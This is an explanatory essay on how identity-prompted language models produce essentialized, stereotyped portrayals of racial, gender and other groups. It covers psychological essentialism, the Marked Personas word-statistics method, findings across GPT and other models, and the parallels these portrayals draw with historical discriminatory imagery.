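# Essentialized Portrayals of Social Groups in Identity-Prompted Language Model Text

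## What essentialism means and what an identity prompt does

An identity prompt tells a language model to write or answer as a member of a named social group. Researchers use such prompts to simulate survey respondents, and companies sell simulated people as substitutes for participants in user studies. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) used the wording "Speak from the perspective of [identity] living in America." In one prompt, they made the identity a person with impaired vision and asked for thoughts on immigration. OpenAI's GPT-4, a leading model when they ran the test in 2023, produced a speaker who perceives the issue differently because they cannot fully see the crowds at the border, and who bases their opinions on sounds, words and feelings that other people describe. Much of the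 answer was about eyesight, although the question was about legal status and border security.

That answer isn't hostile, and some people with impaired vision might say something like it. But it presents people who may have little in common beyond poor sight as if their sight explained their politics. An essentialized portrayal is a text, or a set of texts, that presents a group's members as defined by a few fixed traits. Many of the traits in model output recall portrayals once used to justify discrimination. Whether a given output is essentialized depends on the meaning of essentialism, a term psychologists developed to describe people's beliefs, and on how a prompt affects the text that follows it.

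### From prompt to portrayal

A language model computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) write this as P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), where each w is a token, in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. The program draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. An identity prompt comes near the start of the text, so every later probability depends partly on its words, such as "a person with impaired vision". If those words mostly occurred near talk of sight in the training data, tokens about sight become more likely, and each one that appears further raises the probability of others.

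*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the same process in terms of characters. During pre-training, a model learns to predict text from a large corpus and becomes able to simulate many of the people and fictional figures in it. Later training refines one character, the helpful assistant that users normally meet. An identity prompt asks the model for a different character. The imagined individual that the model is told to describe or speak as is usually called a persona, although *Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) uses the word for the resulting description.

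However, the prompt yields a distribution of possible characters rather than one particular person, and this distribution narrows as the text grows. Shanahan and colleagues compare the situation to a game of twenty questions in which the model is supposed to have thought of an object but has not settled on one. If the player gives up, asks for the object and then has the model regenerate its reply, the new reply will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers.

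A single answer is therefore only one sample, and the speaker who discussed immigration in terms of eyesight might be typical or rare. Researchers have to sample repeatedly to find out. Cheng and colleagues generated 90 self-descriptions for each group from each of two models, 15 for each of six wordings of the prompt. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson collected 100 answers per group for most of their questions. With samples of that size, researchers can count how often a trait recurs and measure how much the answers differ.

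Even 100 answers to one prompt can't show how much the identity contributed, since the model might have written much the same for anybody. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, isolate the contribution by comparing two prompts that differ in one attribute of the persona. The model must choose between answers A and B, and the persona effect is the difference in the log odds, log p(A) − log p(B), between the two prompts. If the probability of A is 0.7 for a persona with high risk tolerance and 0.5 for one with low risk tolerance, the log odds are about 0.85 and 0, so the effect is about 0.85. An effect of zero would mean that the attribute made no difference to that answer.

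The size of these effects varies widely. Across the seven pairs of small open models that Zhou and colleagues compared, the training that follows pre-training multiplied the average effect by between 0.76 and 4.96. The effect can also be close to zero. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) replaced the entire demographic identity in prompts to Mistral-7B, another small open model, and its predictions of how groups answer survey questions changed by less than 2% of their error. The model's internal activations did contain usable information, and in places they arranged the groups partly as real opinion surveys do, but little of this information affected the answers. Robbani tested only closed survey questions, and an identity can probably influence a free self-description more. Still, the result shows that we can't assume naming a group always changes what a model produces.

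### Essentialism as a belief

The psychologists Douglas Medin and Andrew Ortony proposed psychological essentialism in 1989. *Why essences are essential in the psychology of concepts* (Ahn, Kalish and colleagues, 2001) restates it as the claim that people act as if a category had some essential property that determines what belongs to it and causes its visible features. On this account, people think a tiger has stripes and roars because of something deeper about being a tiger. They expect one hidden cause with many visible effects, so they still count a three-legged albino tiger that cannot roar as a tiger.

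People can believe that a category has an essence without knowing what the essence is. Gelman (2025), in *Childhood Essentialism*, calls this a placeholder, a belief that something is there with the details left blank. Psychologists therefore detect it indirectly. In one task, children hear about a newborn rabbit that is raised by monkeys and never sees another rabbit. By age four or five, children tend to answer that it will prefer carrots to bananas and be good at hopping. Gelman also stresses that essentialism describes how people think, not how the world is. When applied to human groups, the belief is often plainly false. In one survey, most Americans agreed that two people of the same race are always more genetically similar than two people of different races, which is untrue.

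The imagined essence can be cultural instead of biological. *The (Biological or Cultural) Essence of Essentialism* describes cultural essentialism about race as the belief that each racial category has a fixed pattern of values, practices and ways of life. Someone can believe this and still reject the idea that race has a genetic basis.

In 2000, Haslam, Rothschild and Ernst made the best-known attempt to break essentialist belief into its parts. They gathered nine elements of essentialism from philosophy, anthropology and psychology, then had participants rate 40 social categories, including vegetarians, Catholics and old people, on each one. According to *When the Minority Thinks “Essentially” Like the Majority* (Gill and Mendes, 2016), the ratings fell into two dimensions. The first, naturalness, is the degree to which a category seems natural and sharply bounded, with necessary features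 and a membership that people can't change and that stays stable over time. The second, group unity, which psychologists call entitativity, covers how alike the members seem, how much membership reveals about a person, and whether an underlying reality seems to hold the category together.

A group can score high on one dimension but not the other. *Lay Theories of Essentialism* (Demoulin, Leyens and Yzerbyt, 2006) reports that in the same data, gender, race and ethnicity stood out as natural, while religious and political groups and sexual orientations stood out as unified. Later researchers have divided the belief differently. The lists Gelman collects have from four to eleven components, and there is no consensus on the right number.

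One disagreement about the dimensions affects how to interpret model output. The social psychologist David Hamilton, whose argument Gill and Mendes accept, argues that group unity should not count as essentialism. Members of a group may seem alike because they grew up in similar circumstances or made similar choices, and an observer who notices this need not believe they share a deeper nature. Demoulin and colleagues instead treat belief in an essence as a separate belief, which researchers should ask about directly and which can accompany either naturalness or unity. Most of what researchers can count in model answers, such as how similar they are and how well the group label predicts them, corresponds to unity. If Hamilton is right, these counts cannot show essentialism without further evidence that the text presents the traits as part of the group's nature.

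The two are still worth studying together because each can strengthen the other. In an experiment that Gill and Mendes recount, participants read about 15 people from two fictional groups. Four-fifths of one group worked in a city and four-fifths of the other raised children, but the descriptions gave both groups the same personality traits. Participants still judged the child-raising group to be more caring and communal. This tendency was stronger when the experimenters described the groups as two different species, which implied that they had different natures.

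Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller, in *Psychological essentialism of human categories* (2007), describe essentialism as an ordinary way of representing categories, so it is not limited to bigots. They say it varies across cultures, categories and contexts, and strongly affects how people perceive and treat one another.

### Where stereotypes, flattening and error come apart from it

A stereotype is a trait widely associated with a social group, whether or not anyone thinks the trait is innate. Suppose that nine in ten people from some island swim well, and that outsiders know it. One outsider attributes this to childhoods spent by the sea and expects an islander who grew up inland to swim no better than anyone else. Another thinks islanders are born with a talent for swimming and expects the one who grew up inland to learn immediately. Both hold the same fairly accurate stereotype, but only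 the second outsider essentializes the islanders, because he treats the trait as innate.

Suppose a model writes 100 self-descriptions by islanders. If all 100 are almost entirely about swimming, the portrayal is flattened, meaning that the descriptions vary less than real islanders' would, even though each might be true of somebody. If the descriptions vary widely but half the speakers are fishermen, on an island where nobody fishes, the portrayal is inaccurate but not flat. If the set has the right number of swimmers and a realistic range of other interests, but every swimmer's description attributes the swimming to blood, the wording is still essentialist.

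Real people also explain the same stereotype in different ways. In the experiments in *Exploring people's thoughts about the causes of ethnic stereotypes*, participants explained common ethnic stereotypes. They were less likely to attribute ethnic differences to genes if they had first reflected on how similar human genomes are. Those who believed in genetic essentialism gave more weight to genes and less to environment.

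Model output adds a complication because a text holds no beliefs. Shanahan and colleagues argue that ascribing beliefs or goals to the underlying model is a mistake, although a character it simulates can appear to have them. Marks and colleagues likewise distinguish the model from the characters in its text. A persona who says that swimming is in the blood is expressing an essentialist opinion, but this is not evidence of what the model "thinks". Calling a body of output essentialized therefore describes the text itself: which traits recur across the members of a group, how little those members vary, and whether the wording presents the traits as belonging to the kind.

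The last of these is the easiest to miss when counting words. In one self-description that Cheng and colleagues obtained from GPT-4, a Black woman praises the "crown" of hair that generations of strong Black women have passed down to her. In another, an Asian woman's eyes seem to hold the stories and secrets of her ancestry. The white man in the same collection has pale skin that reddens when he is careless with sunscreen. GPT-4 presents the two women's features as inherited from their group, but presents his skin simply as a fact about him.

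Much of the recent measurement, by contrast, focuses on variation. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories*, borrow the idea of essentialism from social psychology and look for it in simulated survey respondents whose identity labels predict their answers too well. Such respondents vary less within groups and differ more between groups than real respondents do. This definition is workable for surveys, but it captures group unity and leaves out the wording, so Hamilton's objection fully applies to it.

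The same paper holds that conditioning a model on demographic labels is not inherently essentialist, whereas Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson call essentialization, the reduction of identities to fixed characteristics, an inherent premise of identity prompting. The first position seems right if "essentialist" describes the text a model produces, because a prompt that names a group could in principle produce varied answers in neutral wording. Some prompts, however, ask for the typical member of a group. A template in *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) tells the model to answer as, for example, "a person that identifies as female" and to match as closely as possible the responses that someone from this demographic is likely to give. *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026) warns about this aim because training a model to reproduce a group's most common answer could reinforce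 the assumption that membership determines what an individual prefers.

### Four reasons for naming an identity

The harm an essentialized answer does depends on the purpose of the identity prompt. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson surveyed 15 papers and identified four reasons for putting a demographic identity into a prompt.

Some questions depend entirely on group membership. Any woman can validly answer "What is it like to be a woman in American society today?" because she is a woman, and nobody else can answer from experience. Identity is relevant but not decisive in other cases, such as opinion polls on immigration or surveys about harassment at work. It can also matter when a judgment is subjective. Annotators of different backgrounds may reasonably disagree about whether a message is offensive, a standard labelling task, and a developer may want the labels to reflect several backgrounds.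 Finally, someone may want more varied output, such as a designer hoping for unexpected reactions to a product, or someone asking what people think of chatbots in therapy.

Essentialism matters most when the answer depends on belonging to the group, because a few stock traits then replace testimony that only members can give. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson had found no published study that used models in exactly this way, but they expected such uses to follow. They consider subjective labelling less worrying, and sometimes permissible, partly because they found the weakest effects there when they compared model and human answers.

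Using identity prompts to get more varied answers is easier to defend than using them to replace human participants, because the output is meant to add to what people contribute. But naming a group can widen the range of answers only if identity affects the answer in one of the ways already described. Essentialized portrayals also defeat this purpose more directly than the others, because a designer who asks for ten identities to hear something new may get the same few traits from every speaker in each group.

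## The words that set prompted groups apart

If a model describes the members of a group with the same few traits, the words for those traits will recur, and researchers can count them. Cheng and colleagues developed a method for this called Marked Personas, which several later teams have adapted. The name comes from an idea in linguistics about which groups speakers explicitly name.

### Marked and unmarked groups

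Linguists call a form marked when it carries something its counterpart lacks. The English plural "dogs", for example, adds -s to the singular. In 1982 the linguist Linda Waugh extended the idea to social categories. She observed that masculinity tends to be the default gender, and that American texts usually mention a person's race only if the person is not white. A marked group is therefore one whose identity speakers usually name, while an unmarked group is one they treat as the default and leave unnamed.

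When a sentence doesn't name a group, listeners fill in the default, so the sentence isn't neutral. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), an audit of two image generators, cites experiments in which masculine words meant to include everyone led listeners to think of men, even when they were explicitly told to take the words generically.

Identity prompts name unmarked and marked groups equally explicitly, as in "Imagine you are a white man" and "Imagine you are a Black woman." If the model still writes about the white man's sunscreen and the Black woman's ancestors, the form of the prompt can't explain the difference.

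### From personas to a list of words

Cheng and colleagues covered five racial or ethnic groups (Asian, Black, Latine, Middle Eastern and White) and three genders (man, woman and nonbinary), which combine into 15 groups. One of their prompts read "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." They collected 2,700 personas from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The most distinctive words did not differ significantly between wordings of the prompt, so they pooled the results. They chose white people and men as the unmarked groups, citing research that found both to be the default in web text.

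The next step is to find the words that separate one group's personas from the default group's, but the obvious methods fail. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) showed why in *Fightin' Words*, using US Senate speeches on abortion. When they subtracted one party's word counts from the other's, "the" and "of" came out as Republican words because Republicans had said more. Comparing proportions corrects for that, but the most common words also fluctuate most by chance, so "to" topped the Democratic list and "the" topped the Republican one. Deleting such function words would also delete "her", which has political content in a debate about abortion. Ratios give too much weight to rare words, because a word that only one side used gets an infinite ratio.

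Their solution compares the odds of a word in the two sets of texts, steadies both with a background count, and divides by the uncertainty. Let c₁ be the number of times the word occurs in the target group's texts and N₁ the total number of words there. Let c₂ and N₂ be the same for the default group, and p and P the same for a background body of text. As Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Identities*, write it, the calculation is:

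δ = log[(c₁ + p) / (N₁ + P − c₁ − p)] − log[(c₂ + p) / (N₂ + P − c₂ − p)]

z = δ / √[1/(c₁ + p) + 1/(c₂ + p)]

Each fraction in the first line is the word's odds, meaning its uses divided by the uses of all other words. The difference δ is positive when the word is more frequent in the target group's texts. The square root in the second line estimates how much δ could vary by chance, and it is large for rare words.

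Statisticians call the background count an "informative Dirichlet prior." Both groups start with the same imaginary text, in which the word occurs p times out of P, so any difference between them comes from the real texts. Cheng and colleagues took the background from the other personas in their collection. An uninformative prior, such as the one in *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026), gives every word the same small starting count instead.

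In an invented example, a word occurs 30 times in 10,000 words of personas for one group, 3 times in 10,000 for the default group, and 5 times in 10,000 in the background. The odds are then 35/19,965 and 8/19,992, and δ is the difference of their natural logarithms, about 1.48. The uncertainty is √(1/35 + 1/8), about 0.39, so z is about 3.8.

The prior hardly changes z for a word this frequent. But if a word occurs three times for one group and never for the other, with a background count of 1 in 10,000, δ would be infinite without the prior, whereas z is only about 1.2 with it.

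Cheng and colleagues kept words with z above 1.96. If two groups really used a word equally often, chance alone would put z above 1.96 or below −1.96 about once in 20 tries. A high z means a difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't measure the size of the difference. With ten times as much text at the same rates, z in the first example would rise from 3.8 to about 12, although the word would be no more typical of the group.

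For a combined identity, such as Asian woman, they compared the personas with all the white personas and then with all the men, and kept only the words that set the group apart both times. They present this as a way to find stereotypes that arise where race and gender meet. However, the white personas include men and nonbinary people, so a word associated with women in general can pass both tests. For example, "her" appears on the list for every combined group of women. To find words specific to Asian women, an analyst would have to compare their personas with those of white women and those of Asian men.

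### What GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced

Cheng and colleagues generated the GPT-3.5 personas in December 2022 and the GPT-4 personas in May 2023, and OpenAI has replaced both models several times since. In the GPT-4 texts, words such as "blue", "blonde", "pale" and "freckles" distinguished white personas, "strength", "resilience" and "community" distinguished Black personas, and "headscarf", "religious" and "traditional" distinguished Middle Eastern personas. Several marked groups shared "culture" and "heritage". The words for nonbinary personas, such as "identity", "norms" and "expectations", were largely about being nonbinary. The personas described Asian women as "petite" and "delicate" and Latina women as "vibrant" and "curvaceous", portrayals with a long history. "Resilient" and "resilience" occurred mainly in personas of Black women and other women of color.

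The pattern also appeared in fiction. When the team asked for 30 stories about each group, the only words that set the unmarked groups apart, besides explicit labels, were neutral ones like "town" and "shop". "Martial arts" distinguished stories about Asian characters, and phrases like "worked hard" distinguished stories about marked groups, especially women of color.

Cheng and colleagues removed pronouns and explicit mentions of race and gender from the personas, then trained classifiers to decide whether a persona belonged to a given group. Average accuracy was 0.92 for GPT-3.5 and 0.96 for GPT-4. These figures are less impressive than they look, because a classifier that always answered "no" would be right 14 times in 15 for a combined race and gender group, and about 87% of the time on average across the race, gender and combined groups. GPT-4's personas still contained a good deal of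 information about the group, since the classifiers were wrong about 4% of the time, compared with about 13% for always answering "no".

Monroe and colleagues had warned against using a classifier to choose distinctive words. A classifier predicts the group from the words, but the group is already known and the word choice needs explaining. Cheng and colleagues used a classifier only to support their main list of words, and the words it identified overlapped considerably with that list.

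Cheng and colleagues also gave the models the prompts used in *Surfacing Racial Stereotypes through Identity Portrayal* (2022), in which Black and white crowd workers described themselves and then an imagined person of the other race. In both sets of responses, they counted words from published lists of stereotypes about Black and white Americans. The models' personas contained more of these words than the human ones did.

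But the stereotype list used in this test is a limited measure. Of the words on the Black list, the models used only those that sound favorable or neutral, such as "tall" and "athletic", and never "lazy", "criminal" or "dangerous". GPT-3.5 used the favorable words even more often in its white personas than in its Black ones, so this count rates the white personas as more stereotypically Black. The list also missed phrases such as those describing hair as an inherited "crown". The claim that the models stereotyped more than people rests on this count, so it is weaker evidence than the word lists.

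Tests for hostility would also have found nothing, because a text can describe every Black woman as strong and every Latina as vibrant without containing an insult. On a sentiment scale from −1 to +1, the average GPT-4 persona scored 0.83 and the average GPT-3.5 persona 0.93, and none of the main distinctive words was negative.

### Praise for what a group was denied

A few of the distinctive words contradict old stereotypes, and each names something the group had historically lacked. In the GPT-3.5 personas, "independent" was distinctive only for women, "powerful" and "leader" only for Black people, and "authentic" and "embrace" only for nonbinary people, who have often suffered for expressing themselves.

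Cheng and colleagues explain why this could still do harm by drawing on the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that people in conversation expect each other to say what is relevant. When a remark seems to have no point, listeners look for one. If a host introduces only one guest as honest, people will wonder why the host mentioned it. By the same reasoning, calling a woman independent suggests that independence is remarkable in a woman, which revives the assumption that women are usually dependent, even though the compliment seems to reject it.

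Cheng and colleagues did not test this argument on readers. Someone who reads a single persona can't see that the men's personas lack the word, so the inference must draw on what that reader already believes about women. The argument is more convincing for someone who reads many such texts, or for a company that generates thousands of them.

The same pattern appears in *Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026), in which GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and two Llama models gave feedback on 600 essays by eighth graders. For each essay, only the description of the student changed between prompts. "Powerful" was distinctive only in feedback to students described as Black. The prompt identified the student, not the writer of the feedback, so the pattern isn't confined to text in which a model takes on an identity and describes itself.

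Cheng and colleagues suspected that these words came from OpenAI's efforts to reduce bias, but they could not check because OpenAI had not disclosed its methods.

### Model personas beside self-descriptions

The crowd workers in the 2022 comparison were all Black or white. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues recruited a wider sample in the United States and asked each person six open questions, including "Please describe your average day." After removing answers that looked machine-written, they had 756 answers from 126 people. In 2025 they put the same questions to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5, giving the models personas that each matched a participant.

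Every model answered as each participant four times, each time with a different amount of detail about the person. The shortest prompt gave only race, the next added age, and the third added gender. The longest also gave occupation, nationality and relationship status. This produced 1,512 personas and 9,072 answers.

Race stayed prominent even when prompts were more detailed. In one example from Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2025), the preprint of the study, an African American engineer created with the longest prompt names resilience as one of her defining traits and attributes it to decades of often being the only woman and person of color in the room. The human answer printed beside it comes from a single parent of five who volunteers as a patient advocate and spends too much time in doctors' offices. Penn State's *Chatbots overemphasize sociodemographic stereotypes, researchers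 report* describes a chatbot that, playing a 50-year-old Black woman, brings up gospel music, tough love, social justice and natural hair care. A real person might well mention one or two of these, but people's answers generally did not include them all.

The same statistic that Cheng and colleagues used, again with white personas as the default, produced lists that can be compared with theirs. The table shows a selection from each.

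| Group | GPT-4 in 2023 (Cheng and colleagues) | Three models in 2025 (Narayanan Venkit and colleagues) | People describing themselves (same study) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | strength, resilience, community, powerful, crown | atlanta, resilience, community, justice, jazz | skills, analytical, career, tech, friendly |
| Asian | almond-shaped, petite, smooth, delicate, heritage | parents, heritage, immigrant, expectations, kimchi | math, patient, anime, student, games |
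| Latine or Hispanic | vibrant, passionate, dancing, family, roots | abuela, salsa, cultural, roots, arroz | technical, science, god, design, freedom |
| White | blue, fair, blonde, pale, freckles | midwest, hiking, kids, honesty, town | husband, home, southern, children, house |

Words about the body dominate the first column and barely appear in the second. This is probably partly because the later study asked about skills, values and daily routine as well as for a self-description. "Resilience", "community", "heritage" and "roots" appear in both studies despite the different models and questions. The words people used are mostly about work, home and hobbies, whatever the group.

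The later texts were also more cheerful than people's own. One sentiment classifier gave Hispanic personas an average of 0.81 and Hispanic participants 0.48.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues then scored the texts on four measures from creativity research. Diversity is the average difference in meaning between the answers in a set. Surprisal is the average change in meaning from one sentence to the next. Complexity combines rare vocabulary with the spread of meanings within an answer. Novelty compares the variety of one group's answers with that of the whole collection.

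With the race-only prompt, diversity was 1.684 for white personas but 1.388 for Black, 1.190 for Hispanic, 1.110 for Asian and 1.101 for Native American personas. Among the human participants, the five groups were much closer, between 1.857 and 1.974. The longest prompt raised the models' overall diversity from 1.621 to 1.713, compared with 1.910 for people, closing about a third of the gap. That gain is small given that the longest prompts described 126 different lives, while the race-only prompt was the same for every persona in a group.

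The other measures add less. Surprisal was 1.267 for the longest prompt and 1.276 for people, which is too small a difference to matter, although the paper reports a significant difference between models and people. Novelty was much higher for the models, but a group also scores as novel when its answers are unusually alike, so this largely repeats the diversity result. The scores are useful only for comparing one group or prompt with another, because their scale doesn't match the printed formulas. The formula for complexity can't exceed 1, yet the models average about 1.7, and the formula for diversity can't yield 1.9 for hundreds of texts.

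The paper calls the overall pattern algorithmic othering, meaning that minority identities become hypervisible but less authentic. The text constantly draws attention to the persona's race while making it hard to see the persona as an individual.

### What a distinctive word can show

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues told the models which race to portray, but they introduced the human survey as a study of how people express identity through self-description, and its questions never mentioned race. A person asked to "describe yourself as an Asian woman" would probably also say more about being Asian and a woman, so some of the gap between models and people likely comes from the instruction.

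Tan and colleagues included a prompt with no description of the student, which makes it possible to estimate how much naming any race contributes by itself. The 20 words most distinctive of feedback to Black students made up 1.04% of the feedback when the prompt gave no description. That share rose by 1.87 percentage points when the student was described as Black and by 0.35 when the same student was described as white. Mentioning any race therefore accounts for roughly a fifth of the increase, and the rest depends on which race is mentioned. The equivalent shares for Hispanic and Asian students are about 16% and 23%. Feedback calls for less discussion of identity than a self-description does, so these proportions may not apply to self-descriptions. They do suggest that a prompt's invitation to discuss identity explains some of the effect, but less than half.

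The choice of default group also matters. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires the analyst to decide in advance which identities are unmarked. *The Personality Trap* (2026) examined the personas that models produce when the prompt doesn't specify identity. Most were white, although about 35% of those from a version of Claude 3.5 were Asian. Gender was less consistent. Two Llama models leaned towards men, GPT-3.5 and the Claude model leaned towards women, and about 29% of GPT-4o's personas were nonbinary. White is therefore a reasonable default for most of these models, but the case for "man" rests more on the history of English than on the models' output.

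Reversing a comparison only changes the sign of z, so the choice of default can't create a difference between two groups. But it determines which differences researchers look for, and it hides any traits the default group shares with the others. If a model also described white people as resilient, "resilience" would disappear from every list, even though the portrayals of Black women would be as uniform as before.

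A distinctive word is not necessarily a stereotype. "Freckles" accurately describes some white people and few others. "Math" distinguished the Asian participants' own writing from the white participants', and it matches a familiar stereotype. There were only 26 Asian participants, and the formula counts occurrences rather than people, so one participant who repeated "anime" could put it on the list. Interpreting the statistical results therefore requires human judgment, and in all these studies the researchers read the lists and related them to the literature on stereotypes.

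Some words also make a long list by chance. If an analyst tests 2,000 words that two groups use equally often, up to about 50 will pass the 1.96 threshold for the target group. Tan and colleagues reduced this risk by requiring at least 30 occurrences and keeping only words that were significant for more than one model. Even so, when they analyzed two essay topics separately, the top words for identities overlapped by only 24% to 38%, though many of the unmatched words were near-synonyms. A theme that recurs across topics and models is better evidence than any single word.

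### Newer models

Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, applied the method to five open models from the Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. They counted distinctive words instead of interpreting them, using the count as a rough sign of how far a group's self-descriptions depart from the default. Nonbinary personas had the most distinctive words and the least varied texts. Middle Eastern and Hispanic personas had more distinctive words than the other racial groups. The models sometimes answered English prompts in another language, in up to 10.5% of texts for Hispanic personas and at most 0.8% for any other racial group. *Gender and Race Bias in Consumer Product Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026) applied the method to shopping advice and used the word "rice" in recommendations for Asian women as its worked example.

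*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of recent models. It asked 23 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, for short stories in ten languages rather than self-descriptions. Each prompt specified only one attribute of the main character and a situation such as a job interview. The researchers recorded the other attributes the models gave the character, such as job, income or religion, across about 650,000 stories.

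The researchers kept an association between two attributes only if it survived a correction for the number of tests and if the second attribute was at least twice as common among characters with the first as in the stories overall. These criteria guard against chance findings and differences too small to matter. Many of the 1,580 associations that remained in at least one model were common sense, such as older characters being retired. Nonbinary characters tended to work in the arts in all 23 models, and Jewish characters tended to work in finance in 12 of them.

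A panel of 247 people in Britain judged whether each association reinforced a harmful stereotype, and about 15% of the associations met the study's threshold for harm. That figure is probably an underestimate for the other languages, because people in Britain may not recognize stereotypes local to Italy or India. Still, the result suggests that associations can distinguish a group in model text without being demeaning. Every model produced harmful associations, and the more capable models produced no fewer, even though some of them get nearly perfect scores on tests of recognizing bias.

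A list of distinctive words can also miss a stereotype. In *Stereotypically Yours*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave three small recent models (GPT-5-nano, Qwen 3.5-9B and Ministral-14B) personas with a stated race, then had them fill in two psychological questionnaires written for people. Asian male personas scored as more submissive than white male personas in all three models. In the open models, Black, Hispanic and Indigenous male personas scored as more aggressive than white male personas. One item on the submissiveness scale is "I agree that I am wrong, even though I know I'm not." A persona can agree with this without mentioning heritage or food, so a word list would show nothing unusual.

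## How recurring portrayals echo past discrimination

The words that set prompted groups apart often recall older images of the same people, including some once used to defend slavery, colonial rule or immigration bans. Most researchers who study this connection read the output closely and point out its resemblance to portrayals that historians and media scholars have described. This method can be used for any group, but the result depends on the reader's judgment. A few researchers instead compare models' associations with dated records, such as surveys of stereotypes from the 1930s. Their findings are harder to dispute but cover few groups, and the best-known example doesn't rely on identity prompts.

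### Portrayals and their histories

In a study by Cheng and colleagues, GPT-4 described a Black woman whose eyes sparkle with "unspoken strength and resilience". She fits the ideal of the Strong Black Woman, who copes with any hardship and doesn't ask for help. Slave owners made Black women do the same field labor as men, and a belief in the women's natural toughness helped to excuse this. The critics Cheng and colleagues cite focus more on recent decades, in which resilience has become a popular answer to poverty and inequality. People who expect Black women to endure bad conditions have less reason to change those conditions.

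Cheng and colleagues also cite health research, published between 2010 and 2022, that links the ideal to psychological distress, poor health and suicidal behavior. This research suggests that the ideal harms women who are expected to be strong, but it doesn't measure the effects of reading about a resilient persona.

The models tended to describe Asian women as "petite", "delicate" and "smooth". One persona describes a woman whose petite frame lets her go through life unnoticed. Cheng and colleagues connect these words to Western media that present Asian women as exotic, submissive and highly sexual. That image affected the Page Act of 1875, which barred women from China, Japan and other Asian countries from entering the United States for prostitution. Officials applied the law so broadly that it kept out most Chinese women.

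The literary scholar Edward Said described a wider pattern in his 1978 book *Orientalism*. Drawing on Said and later writers, Cheng and colleagues say that Orientalism presents Asia and the Middle East as the opposite against which the West defines itself, and that its romantic, inaccurate images helped justify imperial rule. One example of such romantic imagery is a Middle Eastern nonbinary persona from GPT-4, who wears eyeliner as a tribute to ancient Egyptian royalty and has hair that moves like desert sand.

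Religion also defines many of the Middle Eastern personas, through words such as "faith", "hijab" and "modesty". The prompt specified no religion, and the region has millions of Christians, Jews and nonreligious people. Media scholars such as Jack Shaheen, who studied Arab characters in Hollywood films, have criticized portraying all Arabs as Muslims and Muslims as brutal fanatics. The GPT personas repeat only part of this stereotype, because they are pious but none of their most distinctive words suggests violence.

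The Latina personas have "curves", "rhythm" and "caramel" skin, and "spicy" was among the words that best identified the GPT-3.5 versions. Cheng and colleagues identify this as a trope that media scholars call tropicalism, in which brown skin, bright colors and rhythmic music stand for people from many different countries and make them seem sensual. They don't tie the trope to a particular law or policy, so its link to past discrimination is less direct than it is for the images of Asian women. The portrayal also varies with the model and the questions; the 2025 personas, for example, include "abuela" and "arroz".

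### Roles in stories that name no identity

Language models can portray a social group even when the prompt doesn't name one. For *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024), Shieh, Vassel and colleagues collected 500,000 very short stories from five 2023 models (ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2), using 100 prompts that didn't mention race, gender or sexual orientation. Half the prompts described an ordinary situation, such as a student who excels in science, and half gave one character more power than the other, such as a star student who mentors a struggling one.

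The researchers inferred race from the characters' first names, mainly using Florida voter records, in which people state their own race. They then divided each group's share of the weaker roles, in which characters need help, by its share of the stronger roles. A ratio of 1 means the two shares are equal, and a higher ratio means the group has a larger share of the weaker roles.

The name Maria is the clearest example. It occurred 550 times in the 75,000 classroom stories with a single kind of role. In the 75,000 that paired a strong student with a struggling one, Maria was the strong student 364 times and the struggling student 13,580 times (about 18% of the stories). Sarah was the strong student 10,925 times and the struggling student 5,939 times. In the workplace stories, Jamal held the stronger role once and the weaker role 154 times, while Priya held the weaker role 490 times and never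 the stronger one.

Some of the paper's summary figures are much more dramatic. Latino boys in Claude 2.0's classroom stories were about 1,300 times as likely to be struggling students as star students. Ratios like this become enormous when a group hardly ever appears in the stronger role, so changing a few stories slightly could alter them greatly. The counts for individual names are easier to interpret and show the same pattern.

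The stories often explain the weaker role by making the character a foreigner. In one, John, the best student in his Spanish class, tutors Maria, who has just moved from Mexico and has trouble reading and writing her native language. Ahmed comes from Cairo and struggles with English, and Priya has to adjust to American work culture. A later version of the paper, *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases*, identifies this as the stereotype of the perpetual foreigner, which treats some people as outsiders no matter how long their families have lived in a country. In 1942 the US government began interning about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, on the grounds that they might be loyal to Japan.

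However, part of this pattern may come from the wording of the prompts. In the examples that Shieh and colleagues print, "American" describes only the stronger character, as in "an American software developer who mentors a new employee." This could reasonably imply that the new employee comes from somewhere else. But the wording can't explain why a model would generate characters from Mexico or India rather than Norway, or the portrayal of Jamal, whose stories don't depend on his being foreign.

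In one story, Jamal is a father of three who has lost his job. Sara, a social worker, gets food and summer meals for his family, and he thanks her. Shieh and colleagues call this the white savior stereotype, because the person in difficulty exists mainly to show how good the helper is. An Inuit elder in a ChatGPT 4 story has an even smaller role. He has no name, never speaks, and smiles gratefully at the American doctor who saves him.

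### Imitated speech

In the minstrel shows of nineteenth-century America, white performers in blackface spoke an exaggerated imitation of Black speech, which scripts and songbooks spelled with dropped letters and "dat" for "that". The shows portrayed Black people as foolish and content with their low status. The segregation laws that followed slavery got their nickname, Jim Crow, from a minstrel character.

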